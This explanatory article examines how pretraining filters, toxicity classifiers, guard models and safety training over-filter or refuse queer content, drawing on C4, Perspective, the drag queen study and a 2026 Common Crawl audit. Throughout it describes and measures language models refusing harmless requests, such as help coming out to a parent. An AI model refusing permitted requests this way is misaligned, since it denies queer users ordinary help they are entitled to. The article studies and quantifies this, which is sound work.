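# Unequal refusal and over-filtering of queer content in language models

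## How filters and safety training decide what a language model will say

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn to write by predicting text from large collections of web pages, books and other documents. Developers filter this text before training and teach the model to decline some requests. Often they also run a second system that checks users' requests and the model's replies. These measures target hateful, sexual or dangerous material, and all of them produce errors. The question is whether those errors more often affect queer content, meaning text by or about lesbian, gay, bisexual, transgender and other queer people.

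Tomasev, McKee and colleagues (2021) warned in *Fairness for Unobserved Characteristics* that automated moderation could censor queer expression even when its operators only meant to protect people from abuse. The concern then was mostly about social media posts. Text can be filtered out at more points in a language model, and a mistake at any of them can spread further because, as Axios noted in *GLAAD warns AI could deepen anti-LGBTQ bias*, a handful of models now underlie a much larger number of apps.

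### One sentence on its way through

Take a made-up sentence from a web forum: "I'm gay, and last night I finally told my mum." No reasonable policy forbids it.

The first filter applied to the coming-out sentence is the pretraining filter, a word list or classifier that removes documents before a developer trains a model on them. Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) audited filters of both types in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*. A word list ignores context, so one listed word is enough to remove the text around it. The coming-out sentence contains no slur or sexual term and would probably survive on its own, but a filter that works on whole pages would remove it if someone further down the thread used a listed word, even affectionately. A classifier gives each text a score, and the developer picks the cut-off. If the classifier learned from comments in which "gay" was mostly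 an insult, the word alone can raise the score. Over-filtering is the removal or blocking of acceptable text by an automated filter. Users don't notice it at this stage, but it leaves the model with fewer sentences like this one to learn from.

Such a classifier learns from labels supplied by raters, people whom companies pay to label text or compare model replies. If enough raters mark the coming-out sentence as "sexual", perhaps because they regard homosexuality as an adult topic, the classifier can repeat that judgment across millions of pages. Earlier research cited by Stranisci and colleagues found that hate speech classifiers reproduce their annotators' stereotypes. Raters also contribute to the later stages. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 5 lists preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave)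 among the tasks crowd workers do.

After pretraining, a model will continue almost any text. Safety training then teaches it which requests to decline. Developers usually start with example answers, training the model to imitate good replies, including refusals of harmful requests. They then use preference comparisons, in which a rater or another model picks the better of two replies and training shifts the model towards the preferred replies. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own replies, a scoring system grades them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. When a user types the coming-out sentence and adds, "Help me work out how to tell my dad," the model may decline if the example answers paired refusals with mentions of gay people, or if raters tended to prefer the more cautious reply whenever sexuality came up.

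A model trained to refuse harmful requests may also learn to refuse the harmless wording in them. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) defines a refusal trigger as what remains of a harmful training request once the openly harmful words are removed. In an invented example, "Write a message threatening to out my gay colleague" leaves "Write a message to my gay colleague", and a model that learns to refuse the first may also refuse the second. In the tested models' internal representations, harmless requests that were refused lay closer to these triggers than harmless requests that were answered. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) adds that stock refusal phrases tied to particular keywords in the training examples also affect false refusals. Identity terms (words that name a group, such as "gay" or "transgender") are plausible triggers because requests to harass queer people have to name queer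 people somehow. Whether these terms become triggers depends on the rest of the training data, since enough harmless requests containing the same words, paired with helpful answers, could break the link between those words and refusal.

A separate filter can block an exchange even if the model would have answered. A guard model is a separate model that labels prompts or replies safe or unsafe, and a moderation API is an online service that scores or flags text in categories such as hate and sexual content. These filters vary a good deal in their categories and labels. Meta's Llama Guard 3 has fourteen categories, derived from the company's usage policy, while Alibaba's Qwen3Guard adds a "controversial" label for cases that depend on context. An operator who treats "controversial" as "unsafe" will block more text than one who treats it as "safe".

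A refusal reaches the user as a reply that declines all or part of the request, or sometimes as a bare error code. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) read flags and scores directly from OpenAI's moderation service, but had to search chatbot replies for stock phrases such as "I can't comply with". This search would miss a reply that politely changed the subject, so counts of refusals are generally less reliable than counts of flags.

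### Counting the mistakes

A filter's false positive rate is the share of acceptable texts that it wrongly flags. Suppose an auditor collects 1,000 acceptable texts that mention gay people and 1,000 similar texts that do not. If a filter flags 60 of the texts that mention gay people and 20 of the others, its false positive rates are 6% and 2%. A false refusal, which many researchers call over-refusal, occurs when a chatbot declines a request that breaks no reasonable policy. If a chatbot declines 10 of 500 harmless requests about same-sex couples, its false refusal rate on those requests is 2%.

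The error rate among flagged texts is easy to confuse with the share of acceptable texts that get flagged. Suppose the same filter also correctly flags 100 hateful texts about gay people. It has now flagged 160 texts about gay people, and 60 of them, or 37.5%, were mistakes, even though it flagged 6% of the acceptable ones. Stranisci and colleagues report that their annotators would have kept 88.5% of the sentences that pretraining filters flagged. This is a share of flagged text, so it does not mean that filters remove 88.5% of acceptable text.

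Average refusal rates can also hide differences between groups. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5 declined 0.09% of benign requests through its programming interface and 0.47% on its consumer site, in tests without the additional safeguards that run in production. These very low rates count against any claim that current models refuse sensitive but harmless requests all the time, but they are not broken down by the group that a prompt mentions. If one test prompt in a hundred concerned queer people, and the model declined 5% of those prompts and 0.04% of the rest, the overall rate would still be 0.09%. Nothing suggests that this is happening, but the overall rate cannot rule it out.

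Judging a filter also requires a definition of a mistake. In September 2026 Anthropic described classifiers around its Fable 5.1 model that guard against cyberattacks and deliberately block some benign uses to leave a safety margin. The company reserves the term "false positives" for uses "the classifier is not intended to block". That definition is sensible for tuning a classifier but unsuitable for a fairness audit, because it would count no mistake when a filter designed to block every mention of sexuality blocked the coming-out sentence. A fairness audit needs to judge the text itself, whatever the filter's designers intended.

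### Four things that "censoring queer content" can mean

People who complain about AI and queer content often conflate four different behaviours, and a high refusal rate is bad in only some of them.

The most familiar kind of filtering blocks speech *about* queer people, whoever wrote it, such as a news story on a same-sex wedding or a health page for transgender patients. Queer users then lose information about their own lives, and everyone else loses it too. In a recent audit by Stranisci and colleagues, four of seven systems flagged mentions of transgender people 1.5 to 1.8 times as often as mentions of cisgender (non-transgender) people, though one slur list flagged mentions of cisgender people more often.

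A filter that handles the word "gay" correctly could still block speech *by* queer people, which need not mention queerness at all. The problem is usually style. Friends trade mock insults or use reclaimed slurs, which are slurs that members of the targeted group use among themselves for pride, humour or solidarity. Tomasev and colleagues describe a toxicity detector that rated drag queens' online posts as about as offensive as those of white supremacists.

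A model may also give users worse answers on unrelated topics when they say they are queer. For example, if two men ask for help with insomnia and one mentions his husband, he might get a less complete answer than the other. This difference is hard to measure. Tomasev and colleagues point out that datasets rarely record sexual orientation or gender identity, partly because recording them can put people at risk. An auditor therefore cannot simply sort a company's chat logs by these traits, and has to write the identity into test prompts instead.

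Finally, a model may refuse a request to attack queer people, such as a demand for jokes that demean lesbians. A high refusal rate may protect them here, and it is unfair if models refuse these requests less often than similar requests about other groups. *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (Khorramrouz and Levy, 2025) found that models refuse to produce harmful content about some groups and not others, including differences by sexual orientation. Refusal does not always protect people, though. It helps nobody when a moderator needs sample insults to test a hate speech filter.

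A bare refusal rate for prompts containing the word "lesbian" is therefore close to meaningless. If safety training made a model refuse more attacks and, through refusal triggers, more harmless questions, both changes would raise the rate, and readers could interpret the increase as either progress or censorship.

### The 2026 dispute

GLAAD, the American LGBTQ media advocacy organisation, prompted the current argument in June 2026 by publishing the report *Build for Everyone*. The report accuses AI systems of a range of failures and makes recommendations to developers. It says automated moderation lets anti-LGBTQ abuse through while suppressing legitimate LGBTQ content. Jenni Olson, who directs GLAAD's social media safety programme, told Hendrix (2026), in *GLAAD Maps Where AI Fails LGBTQ People and How to Fix It*, that the report is largely a collection of other people's research. The report's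 passage on suppression relies on a 2024 article by the journalist Sophia Chen and gives no refusal rates.

The report's most prominent case is the opposite of over-filtering, because GLAAD objected to something a model said. In April 2025 GLAAD asked Meta's Llama 4 model about "unwanted same-sex attraction", and the model suggested conversion therapy, the discredited practice of trying to change a person's sexual orientation or gender identity. Olson told Hendrix that the first answer was good, that the problem arose with the second and third prompts, and that GLAAD does not know whether the problem persists.

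From the right, the Daily Caller News Foundation's *Gay Group Has A Problem With Your AI* objected that some of the report's evidence was poor, citing hostile sentences from GPT-2, a model released in 2019, and chatbot quotations from anonymous Reddit posts that left out the users' prompts. These are fair points, and GLAAD concedes that some of its findings rest on models from around 2024. But they concern hostile text that models produced and don't weaken the claim about over-filtering. The article also described the report as a demand that developers make their product "gayer". The two sides may disagree less about false refusals than that suggests. Someone who thinks a chatbot should stay neutral on conversion therapy could still object if it helped only men write letters to their girlfriends.

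### Does safety training add the disparity?

The central question is whether safety training adds its own disparity, passes on one already in the text and labels, or reduces it. Testing a finished model with paired prompts that differ only in the group named can show that a disparity exists, but not where it came from.

To find where a gap in refusals arises, researchers have to give the same pairs of prompts to the same model at successive stages of training. For example, a model might at an early stage decline 2% of harmless requests about straight couples and 4% of those about same-sex couples. If the rates later stand at 5% and 7%, the model has become stricter with everyone and the gap is still two points. Rates of 5% and 15% would mean that the later training had widened the gap, and 1% and 1% that it had removed it. A model straight out of pretraining hardly refuses anything, so at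 that stage researchers have to compare something else, such as how it writes about each group. Stronger evidence would come from comparing two models that differ only in their pretraining filter, or one pretrained model put through two versions of safety training. This is expensive, and outsiders can attempt it only with openly released models.

*The Alignment Veto* (Zahraei, Tur and colleagues, 2025) put 29 sensitive survey questions to OLMo-3 32B, an open model whose developers released its intermediate versions. The model refused 9.3% of them after training on example answers, 18.6% after preference comparisons and 35.7% after reinforcement learning. Across all the models in the study, LGBTQ+ questions drew the most refusals of any sensitive topic, at 42%. Later training stages can therefore add refusals, but they do not have to, since GPT-5 refused sensitive questions hardly more often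 than benign ones and gave the most accurate answers to them. It is less clear how far these findings apply to queer users. The questions came from opinion surveys in the Middle East and North Africa, and many prompts told the model to answer as a person of a given nationality. Refusing to state a country's view of homosexuality is very different from refusing to help someone come out to his father. The study also compared sensitive topics with benign ones, so it did not test whether models treat gay couples differently from straight ones.

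## Toxicity classifiers and the drag queen study

Researchers first measured the problem in classifiers much simpler than today's chatbots. In February 2017 Jigsaw, a Google unit that develops tools against online abuse, launched Perspective. This free moderation API gives a short text a "toxicity" score between 0 and 1. News publishers including the New York Times used it on reader comments, and at its peak it handled 500 million requests a day, according to *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026).

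Some harmless sentences received high toxicity scores. *Not Judging a User by Their Cover* (Jiang and Vosoughi, 2020) lists scores from August 2017: 0.20 for "I am a man", 0.57 for "I am a gay man" and 0.87 for "I am a gay black woman". Other identity terms were affected too, since "I am a white man" scored 0.66. Jigsaw slides published by Data Council, a conference organiser, show a score of 0.82 for "The Gay and Lesbian Film Festival starts today".

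### Why the word "gay" raised the score

In *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, Dixon, Li and colleagues at Jigsaw (2017) traced these errors to the training data. The classifier they studied had learned from 127,820 comments on Wikipedia's Talk pages, where editors discuss articles. Raters had labelled each comment toxic or non-toxic. "Gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of comments overall. For "homosexual" the figures were 0.8% and 0.2%, and for "queer" 0.3% and 0.06%. "Heterosexual" was slightly rarer in toxic comments than in others.

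These percentages allow a rough estimate of how many of the training comments containing "gay" were toxic. In a test sample from the same source, 9.6% of comments were toxic. If the training data had the same share, 100,000 comments would include 9,600 toxic ones, 288 of which would contain "gay". About 500 comments in total would contain the word, so about 58% of them would be toxic, six times the overall rate. Training adjusts a classifier to make fewer mistakes on its examples, and labeling every comment that contains "gay" as toxic would be right more often than wrong on these.

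This can happen even if no rater is prejudiced. According to Jiang and Vosoughi's summary, Jigsaw's explanation is that the labels were mostly correct in context, but the data had too few harmless comments containing identity terms. Some terms were also too rare for a classifier to learn much from them, such as "transgender", which appeared in 0.02% of comments, or roughly 25 of the 127,820. Prejudiced labels could produce the same pattern, however, and the cause can't be identified from a finished classifier's scores.

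Dixon and colleagues measured the error by writing sentence templates and putting many identity terms into each. "I am a gay man" is harmless, and so is the same sentence with "straight" or "Buddhist" in place of "gay". Other templates, such as "I hate all" followed by a group, were toxic whichever group they named. This produced 77,000 test sentences, half of them toxic. As with paired prompts, a difference in scores within a template must come from the identity term. There is also very little doubt about the labels. But people rarely write like this, so a classifier could pass the test and still misjudge real conversation.

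The team then calculated a false positive rate for each identity term and compared it with the rate for the whole test set. In the paper's notation, the measure is

$$\sum_{t \in T} |FPR - FPR_t|$$

where $FPR$ is the overall false positive rate, $FPR_t$ is the rate for sentences containing the term $t$, and $T$ is the set of terms. If the overall rate were 10% and the rate for "gay" were 40%, "gay" would add 0.30 to the total. A perfectly even classifier would score zero, and so would one that wrongly flagged half the harmless sentences about every group. The measure therefore says nothing about whether a classifier is good, only whether it is equally bad for everyone.

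To repair the classifier, the team took 4,620 passages containing the affected identity terms from Wikipedia articles and added them to the training data as non-toxic examples, an increase of less than 4%. They didn't need to have every passage labeled, because Wikipedia articles are rarely toxic. Raters checked 1,000 of the passages and confirmed 99.5% as non-toxic. The team also matched the additions by length, since toxic comments tend to be short and a classifier given only long harmless examples might still associate "gay" with toxicity in short comments.

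The differences in false positive rates fell by 29% in total. A control classifier given 4,620 randomly chosen passages did slightly worse than the original on this measure, so the improvement came from the content of the new examples. Accuracy on ordinary comments hardly changed. The differences in missed toxic comments also shrank, by 16%, which matters because a filter can easily stop flagging harmless mentions of gay people by ignoring abuse of them too.

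Still, most of the disparity remained. The method also requires someone to list the affected terms in advance (this team listed 51), and encyclopedia text has few examples of friends joking with each other. When Jiang and Vosoughi queried Perspective again in 2020, scores for the "I am a..." sentences had clearly improved, but many ordinary tweets still got unjustifiably high scores.

### Measuring bias without choosing a cut-off

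False positive rates depend on the cut-off, and every website that used Perspective could choose its own. In *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019) proposed measures that use the scores themselves. These build on AUC, a standard measure of the probability that a randomly chosen toxic comment scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUC of 1 means the classifier ranks every such pair correctly.

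An invented example shows why one AUC is not enough. Suppose a classifier scores comments that mention gay people at 0.75 if they are harmless and 0.95 if they are toxic, and scores all other comments at 0.2 if harmless and 0.7 if toxic. It ranks the comments within each group perfectly. But a cut-off of 0.65, which catches all the toxic comments, also flags every harmless comment that mentions gay people. Raising the cut-off to 0.8 no longer flags those comments, but it misses every toxic comment that doesn't mention gay people.

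Borkan and colleagues therefore calculate AUC in three ways. The first uses only comments about gay people and measures how well the classifier separates attacks from harmless mentions. The second compares harmless comments about gay people with toxic comments about anything else. A low value suggests false positives, so this version would reveal the problem in the example. The third compares toxic comments about gay people with harmless comments about anything else, and a low value suggests that the classifier will miss abuse.

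All of these can miss a smaller shift. If the harmless comments about gay people scored 0.4 instead of 0.75, a cut-off of 0.5 would produce no errors, although those comments would still be closer to the cut-off than other harmless comments. The team's other measure, the Average Equality Gap, can detect this. It pairs harmless comments about the group with harmless comments about other things and records how often the comment about the group scores higher. With no bias, this should happen in half the pairs, giving a gap of zero. If it happened in 80% of pairs, the gap would be 0.3, and the maximum is 0.5. The same calculation works for toxic comments.

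Even together, these measures don't detect a difference when a classifier's scores for one group are more spread out but have the same average. They also depend on reliable labels, so a rater's prejudice would count as the truth. To avoid relying on templates, the team released nearly two million real comments with human labels, including 450,000 comments also labeled for the identities they mention.

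### Eighty drag queens on Twitter

These measures consider whom a comment mentions but not who wrote it. Dias Oliva, Antonialli and Gomes (2021), in *Fighting Hate Speech, Silencing Drag Queens?*, looked instead at speech by queer people. The researchers, from the Brazilian centre InternetLab, collected tweets by 80 former contestants on *RuPaul's Drag Race*, an American television competition for drag performers. They compared these with tweets by Michelle Obama, as an example of inoffensive speech, and by Donald Trump and several white nationalists, including David Duke and Richard Spencer, as examples of offensive speech. They ran 114,204 tweets through Perspective.

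The drag queens' average scores ranged from about 0.17 to 0.38, and the white nationalists' from about 0.21 to 0.29. Trump's average was 0.22. Some drag queens therefore scored above every white nationalist in the sample, while others scored below all of them. Part of the drag queens' wider range is expected, because the sample included 80 of their accounts and only a handful of white nationalists', and a larger group usually has more extreme members. The finding still reflects badly on Perspective, because a toxicity detector should not have much trouble separating entertainers from people known for promoting racism.

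Dias Oliva and colleagues explain the scores with the linguistic concept of mock impoliteness, an insult that both sides understand as friendly. Among drag queens and other queer people, it can take the form of "reading", in which friends trade inventive insults. The researchers draw on earlier studies of queer speech that describe reading as a way of coping with hostility, and partly as practice for it. For example, a performer might answer a friend's new photo with "Bitch, who let you out in that wig?", and the friend might laugh and reply with something worse. Perspective would receive the performer's sentence without the photo, the reply or any information about their friendship. When the researchers read the tweets, they found words that would usually be offensive used with quite different meanings.

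The labels used to train Perspective probably made this harder. Jigsaw publicly defined a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable *and* likely to make people leave a discussion. Hartmann and colleagues point out that the instructions for raters required only one of these conditions. The joke about the wig is rude but unlikely to drive anyone away, so it would not count as toxic under the published definition but could under the raters' instructions.

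### Scores are not removals

The study scored tweets for toxicity. The researchers could still collect these tweets, which means that Twitter had left them up. The study did not count bans, but Leiden Science Magazine's *AI*, an article on automated hate speech detection, cites it for the claim that drag queens are the most-banned demographic on Twitter.

An average score is also a poor guide to what a filter would remove. Two accounts could both average 0.30 and be filtered very differently. If every tweet on the first scores 0.30, a filter with a cut-off of 0.7, a common choice in research, removes nothing. If a quarter of the tweets on the second score 0.9 and the rest 0.1, the same filter removes a quarter of them. A score of 0.30 also doesn't mean that a tweet has a 30% chance of being toxic in real life, because, as Hartmann and colleagues note, Jigsaw scaled the scores to an artificial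 dataset in which half the comments were toxic. The share of each group's acceptable tweets that exceeded a given cut-off would be more useful, but people who understand the style would first have to judge which tweets are acceptable.

The effect of a high toxicity score also depends on how a website uses it. Dixon and colleagues describe a site where moderators review comments before they appear, starting with those the scores prioritize. Harmless comments containing "gay" might then move up the queue and appear sooner than others. On a site that automatically deletes high-scoring comments, the same classifier would silence people. The drag queen study is good evidence that deleting comments based on Perspective scores would have been risky for queer users, though only weak evidence of how often this happened.

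### Was it the swearing?

Another difficulty is that the drag queens may have sworn much more than the white nationalists they were compared with. White nationalists with a public following have reasons to sound respectable. The ADL, an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism and other hatred, reports in *language of white supremacy* that white supremacists' online conversations contain little profanity. Drag queens swear for fun, and often as part of their work.

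Perspective reacted strongly to swearing. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021) examined comments that Perspective scored high and human participants scored low, and 82% of the examples involved profanity. Jiang and Vosoughi found a similar pattern in tweets from users whom crowd workers had sorted by apparent age, race and gender. "Oh shit! Is that a spider web?" scored 0.91, while a tweet that called immigrants "INVADERS" scored 0.47. Straight comedians or wrestlers might well have scored as high as the drag queens, and comparing the two groups would have separated the effect of swearing from that of queer speech much better.

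But swearing cannot explain every high score, because the film festival sentence contained none. Even when it does, the score can be unfair. Jiang and Vosoughi argue that profanity works as a proxy for age and race, since some groups swear more than others and a classifier that penalises swearing penalises those groups more. They did not test sexual orientation, but the same reasoning applies if friendly insults are more common among queer people. How much this matters depends on the website's rules. A children's site that bans swearing has no reason to exempt drag queens, but a site that bans only abuse would be removing their jokes by mistake.

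Perspective probably had at least two faults that affected queer users. It gave high toxicity scores to some identity terms, which Dixon and colleagues showed with controlled tests, and it mistook rude language for hostile language. The drag queen study does not show how much each fault contributed. Training on harmless encyclopedia passages about gay people helps correct the first fault but does little for the second.

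### When Twitter relied more on automated moderation

Chellappa and Gomez Martinez, two researchers at Emory University, looked for changes in how people wrote. Early in the pandemic, with staff at home, Twitter shifted much of its moderation to AI. The researchers followed 2,751 users from January to May 2020, before, during and after the change, according to *Is AI Censoring Us?*, an article from their own school, Goizueta Business School. Of these users, 1,224 identified themselves as LGBTQ+ in their Twitter profiles. The data covered 1.8 million tweets and 2 million replies.

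The researchers found that LGBTQ+ users' use of reclaimed language fell by 27%. They count words such as "bitch" and "queer" as reclaimed when people use them for teasing or to signal belonging. Chellappa describes the users' language as becoming "more vanilla". Unlike the drag queen study, this evidence comes from a real platform during a change in moderation, and it suggests that automated moderation can alter how a community talks.

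The cause is hard to establish because Twitter changed its moderation just as lockdowns began. People may have joked less because they were frightened, ill or out of work. Comparing LGBTQ+ users with the other 1,527 can account for changes that affected everyone equally, but not for the closure of gay bars and drag shows, which affected the two groups differently. The 27% figure also doesn't separate tweets that Twitter removed from tweets that users decided not to write. Both would be losses, but only removals can count as a filter's false positives, and self-censorship may continue after someone fixes the filter.

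### The end of Perspective

By then Perspective had become part of language model development. Hartmann and colleagues reviewed 241 papers that used or studied it, of which 29 used it to filter training data and 61 to evaluate language models. If a developer removes harmless queer text from the training data because Perspective flagged it, and then evaluates the model with Perspective, the score won't reflect the loss. The score may even improve, because a model that avoids queer slang produces less text that Perspective would flag.

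Jigsaw is now closing Perspective. Its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* says the service will remain active until December 31, 2026, and that the company will not directly help users move to a replacement. Jigsaw attributes the closure to evolving AI capabilities, lower demand for a separate tool of this kind and its own shift to new challenges. The announcement does not mention bias. Chance and Chang (2026) report in *Policy Over Purpose* that platforms are already moving to language models that apply a written moderation policy. Their tests suggest that these systems still struggle with reclaimed slurs.

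Once Perspective closes, researchers will be unable to repeat the early findings on the original system. Repeating them was already difficult because Jigsaw retrained Perspective without giving users fixed versions to return to. When other researchers rescored a well-known collection of prompts with a later version, the number labelled toxic fell by 49%. A drag queen's average from one year is therefore a poor guide to how Perspective would have scored the same tweets a few years later. Hartmann and colleagues have published scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets to keep some comparison possible, and have asked Jigsaw to release the old models and the instructions it gave to raters.

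Perspective's training data will remain in use after Perspective shuts down. Detoxify, which Hartmann and colleagues call the most used open alternative, was trained on comments that Jigsaw released for public competitions. According to its documentation, Detoxify scores profanity as toxic whatever the writer's tone or intent, and may be biased against vulnerable minorities.

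## Filters that clean training data: C4 and the 2026 Common Crawl audit

Jigsaw's comments were also used to train the toxicity filter for Dolma, an open collection of text for building language models. A classifier made for online arguments therefore affects what some models learn from. The pretraining filter that researchers have examined most closely is a much cruder one, a list of words.

### A list made for autocomplete

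The stock image company Shutterstock compiled the list, *Our List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, and Otherwise Bad Words*, to keep obscene words out of its search suggestions. Shutterstock admits that the choice of entries is subjective and gives its test as "What wouldn't we want to suggest that people look at?" This test is sensible for a search box, where a missing suggestion barely affects customers because they can type the word themselves.

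Google researchers repurposed the list to filter the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, or C4, which they built from an April 2019 snapshot of the web archive Common Crawl. They deleted every page that contained a listed word. According to Autostraddle's *How AI Erases Queer Content*, a former employee who worked on C4 told *Nature* that the team chose this list because it was "overly conservative". Google trained its T5 model on C4, which Meta later used for Llama.

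Besides slurs, the list contains ordinary words such as "sex", which a sex education page is unlikely to avoid. The filter judges each page separately, so a gay news site would lose some articles and keep others. It could lose a wedding report for using the term "same-sex", if the software counts "sex" as a separate word. A memoir is at risk because of its length. If the author posts it as a single page and quotes even one slur shouted at him at school, the filter deletes the whole book.

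The size of C4 with and without its word-list filter suggests that a page's length strongly affected whether it was removed. Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) published both versions in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*. The filter cut the corpus from 395 million pages and 198 billion tokens (roughly, words and punctuation marks) to 365 million pages and 156 billion tokens, removing about 8% of the pages but 21% of the text. Removed pages averaged about 1,400 tokens, compared with about 430 for those that remained.

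### What C4 lost

To find out whose pages the list removed, Dodge and colleagues searched for 22 patterns covering words for gender, sexual orientation, race and religion. For each term they calculated the pointwise mutual information between mentioning the term and being removed:

$$\mathrm{PMI}(t, r) = \log \frac{P(t, r)}{P(t)\,P(r)}$$

Here $P(t)$ is the share of pages that mention the term, $P(r)$ is the share that the list removes, and $P(t, r)$ is the share that meet both conditions. A value of zero means that the list removes pages with the term at the average rate, which was about 8%. If it removed 32% of pages mentioning some term (an invented figure), the fraction would be 4 and its logarithm well above zero.

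Words for sexual orientation had the highest values, above words for race and ethnicity. They included "heterosexual" as well as "lesbian", "gay", "bisexual" and "homosexual", so the list seems to penalise discussion of sexuality in general. That doesn't make the effect equal, because people rarely use the word "heterosexual" when they write about straight people. A newspaper that reports the marriage of a man and a woman, for example, just calls it a wedding. Most text about straight couples would therefore not be counted under "heterosexual".

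A high removal rate could still be justified if the pages were pornographic, so Dodge and colleagues read a random sample of 50 removed pages. They found that 36% of those mentioning "gay" and 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" were neither offensive nor sexual. Several dealt with same-sex marriage or dating. The percentages suggest that the team read 50 pages for each word. If so, the true shares could plausibly be anywhere from 24% to 50% for "gay" and from 13% to 35% for "lesbian".

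Most of the removed pages that mentioned gay people or lesbians contained sexual or offensive material. The list may have been more accurate on these pages than on others. When the team sorted 100,000 removed pages into 50 clusters by vocabulary, only 16 clusters, holding 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Others concerned medicine, law, religion or infant care. Clustering is a rougher method than reading, so the two results aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that the filter removed a lot of harmless text on many subjects. A fairness audit would need to compare the share of *all* harmless pages about gay people that the list removed with the same share for other harmless pages, but the study does not report these figures.

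Removal rates also varied by dialect. The list removed 42% of the pages that a dialect classifier labeled African American English, compared with 6.2% of those it labeled White-aligned English. The same filtering can affect some queer slang, because many drag terms began in Black and Latine communities.

### Filters since C4

Unlike Google, Falcon's developers first filtered their dataset, *RefinedWeb*, by web address. According to *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023), they blocked 4.6 million domains and scored other addresses by the words in them, giving more weight to the worst words. Blocking a domain removes a pornographic site without removing a newspaper that prints the word "sex". But the method depends on who compiled the blocklist, and a queer health site on the list would lose every page.

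Outsiders cannot tell what the filters do for most of the best-known models. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025) surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and found that recent ones usually describe their filters vaguely, if at all. It found no account of harm filtering in the reports for GPT-4, Claude, DeepSeek-V3 or Grok-2. C4 is well documented because it is old and open, but it may be a poor guide to a model released this year.

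The same researchers tried seven filters on text from an August 2024 Common Crawl snapshot and counted how many mentions of named people each would remove. Shutterstock's list removed between 1.6% and 4.2%, depending on the person's gender and origin. Hatebase, a list of slurs, removed less than 1%. Hatebase's five most frequent matches included "dykes" and "married to", and the second would catch many wedding announcements, both gay and straight. Perspective, with a strict cut-off, removed about 0.1%.

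Quality filters, which are classifiers that keep pages resembling a trusted source, removed far more. One trained on Wikipedia removed 11% to 17% of the mentions, and one trained on pages that Reddit users had linked to removed 33% to 45%. They were no substitute for a harm filter, since the Wikipedia version kept about nine in ten of the sentences that other filters classified as harmful. Stranisci and Hardmeier had no category for queer people, so their results don't show whether quality filters affect queer text more than other text. They might, since *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) summarises earlier research in which filters of this kind favoured writing from wealthy, educated and urban areas, and an informal forum thread about a first Pride march doesn't closely resemble a Wikipedia article.

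### The 2026 audit

In June 2026, Stranisci and colleagues, again including Hardmeier, published a broader test. They extracted sentences that mentioned gender or regional origin from 102,727 English Common Crawl pages and ran four pretraining filters and three guard models on those sentences. The audit did not cover sexual orientation, so it contains no rates for "gay" or "lesbian". Its evidence about queer people is limited to transgender people and a few smaller gender categories.

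| System | Type | Cisgender mentions flagged | Transgender mentions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shutterstock | Sexual word list | 48.5% | 76.8% |
| Hatebase | Slur list | 5.7% | 3.5% |
| Dolma | Toxicity classifier | 23.0% | 20.5% |
| HateBERT | Abuse classifier | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Llama Guard 3 | Guard model | 21.5% | 38.1% |
| MD-Judge | Guard model | 33.0% | 48.1% |
| Qwen3Guard | Guard model | 43.6% | 68.3% |

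Shutterstock's list and all three guard models flagged transgender mentions much more often. The classifiers from Dolma and HateBERT flagged the groups at nearly the same rates. Hatebase flagged transgender mentions less often, which the researchers attribute to the list's lack of words associated with transgender people. This lower rate may not benefit transgender people, because a slur list that omits anti-transgender slurs will leave that abuse in the training data.

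Results for non-binary people were mixed. Shutterstock's list flagged mentions of non-binary people more often than mentions of men (66.9% against 47.3%), as did Qwen3Guard (52.9% against 42.1%). But MD-Judge flagged them less often (23.8% against 31.3%), and Llama Guard flagged both at almost the same rate. The researchers conclude that all the filters and guard models over-flag marginalised groups, but these numbers do not fully support that conclusion.

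The team also measured how far the systems agreed with each other, using Cohen's kappa, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means complete agreement. Shutterstock's list reached about 0.50 with both MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard, and 0.25 with Llama Guard. The other three filters agreed only weakly with any guard model. It's a little surprising that guard models with billions of parameters agree this much with a list made for an image search box. One explanation is that guard models have learned to react to the same words. Another is that sentences with sexual words often are sexual, and both the list and the guard models detect this. Kappa can't show which is right. If the first explanation is right, the same mistake could affect a user twice, first when a filter removes text the model would have learned from, and again when a guard model blocks the model's reply.

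### Which sentences the auditors counted

The researchers say the rates in the table come from 72,659 sentences that at least one of the four filters had already flagged, so the table does not mean that Qwen3Guard would block two-thirds of all writing about transgender people. They also gave the guard models 257,210 sentences from the same pages that no filter had flagged. Each guard model labeled between 3,921 and 10,800 of these unsafe, or 1.5% to 4.2%, which is much closer to the rate at which they would flag ordinary web text.

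Auditing only flagged sentences can also create an apparent gap between groups that a filter treats identically. Suppose 1,000 sentences mention transgender people, 1,000 mention cisgender people, and the sexual word list flags 20 in each group. The other filters flag 6 more sentences about transgender people and 21 more about cisgender people. An auditor who looked only at flagged sentences would find that the sexual word list flagged 20 of 26 transgender mentions, or 77%, and 20 of 41 cisgender mentions, or 49%. These are almost exactly the published rates for Shutterstock's list.

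The guard models did not help select the sentences, so their gap can't arise in quite this way. But their flags tend to match those of the sexual word list. If flagged sentences about transgender people are mostly sexual, and flagged sentences about cisgender people are more often merely rude, the guard models will flag the sentences about transgender people more often even if they apply the same standard to both groups.

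The published numbers don't quite fit the description, either. If every sentence had been flagged by at least one of the four filters, the filters' rates for each group would add up to at least 100%. They add up to 100.9% for transgender mentions but only 77.3% for cisgender mentions, so at least 22.7% of the cisgender sentences must have escaped all four filters. Perhaps the team used a different cut-off when selecting sentences or included some unflagged ones. Either way, the cisgender group seems to have contained more text that no filter flagged, which alone would lower its rates.

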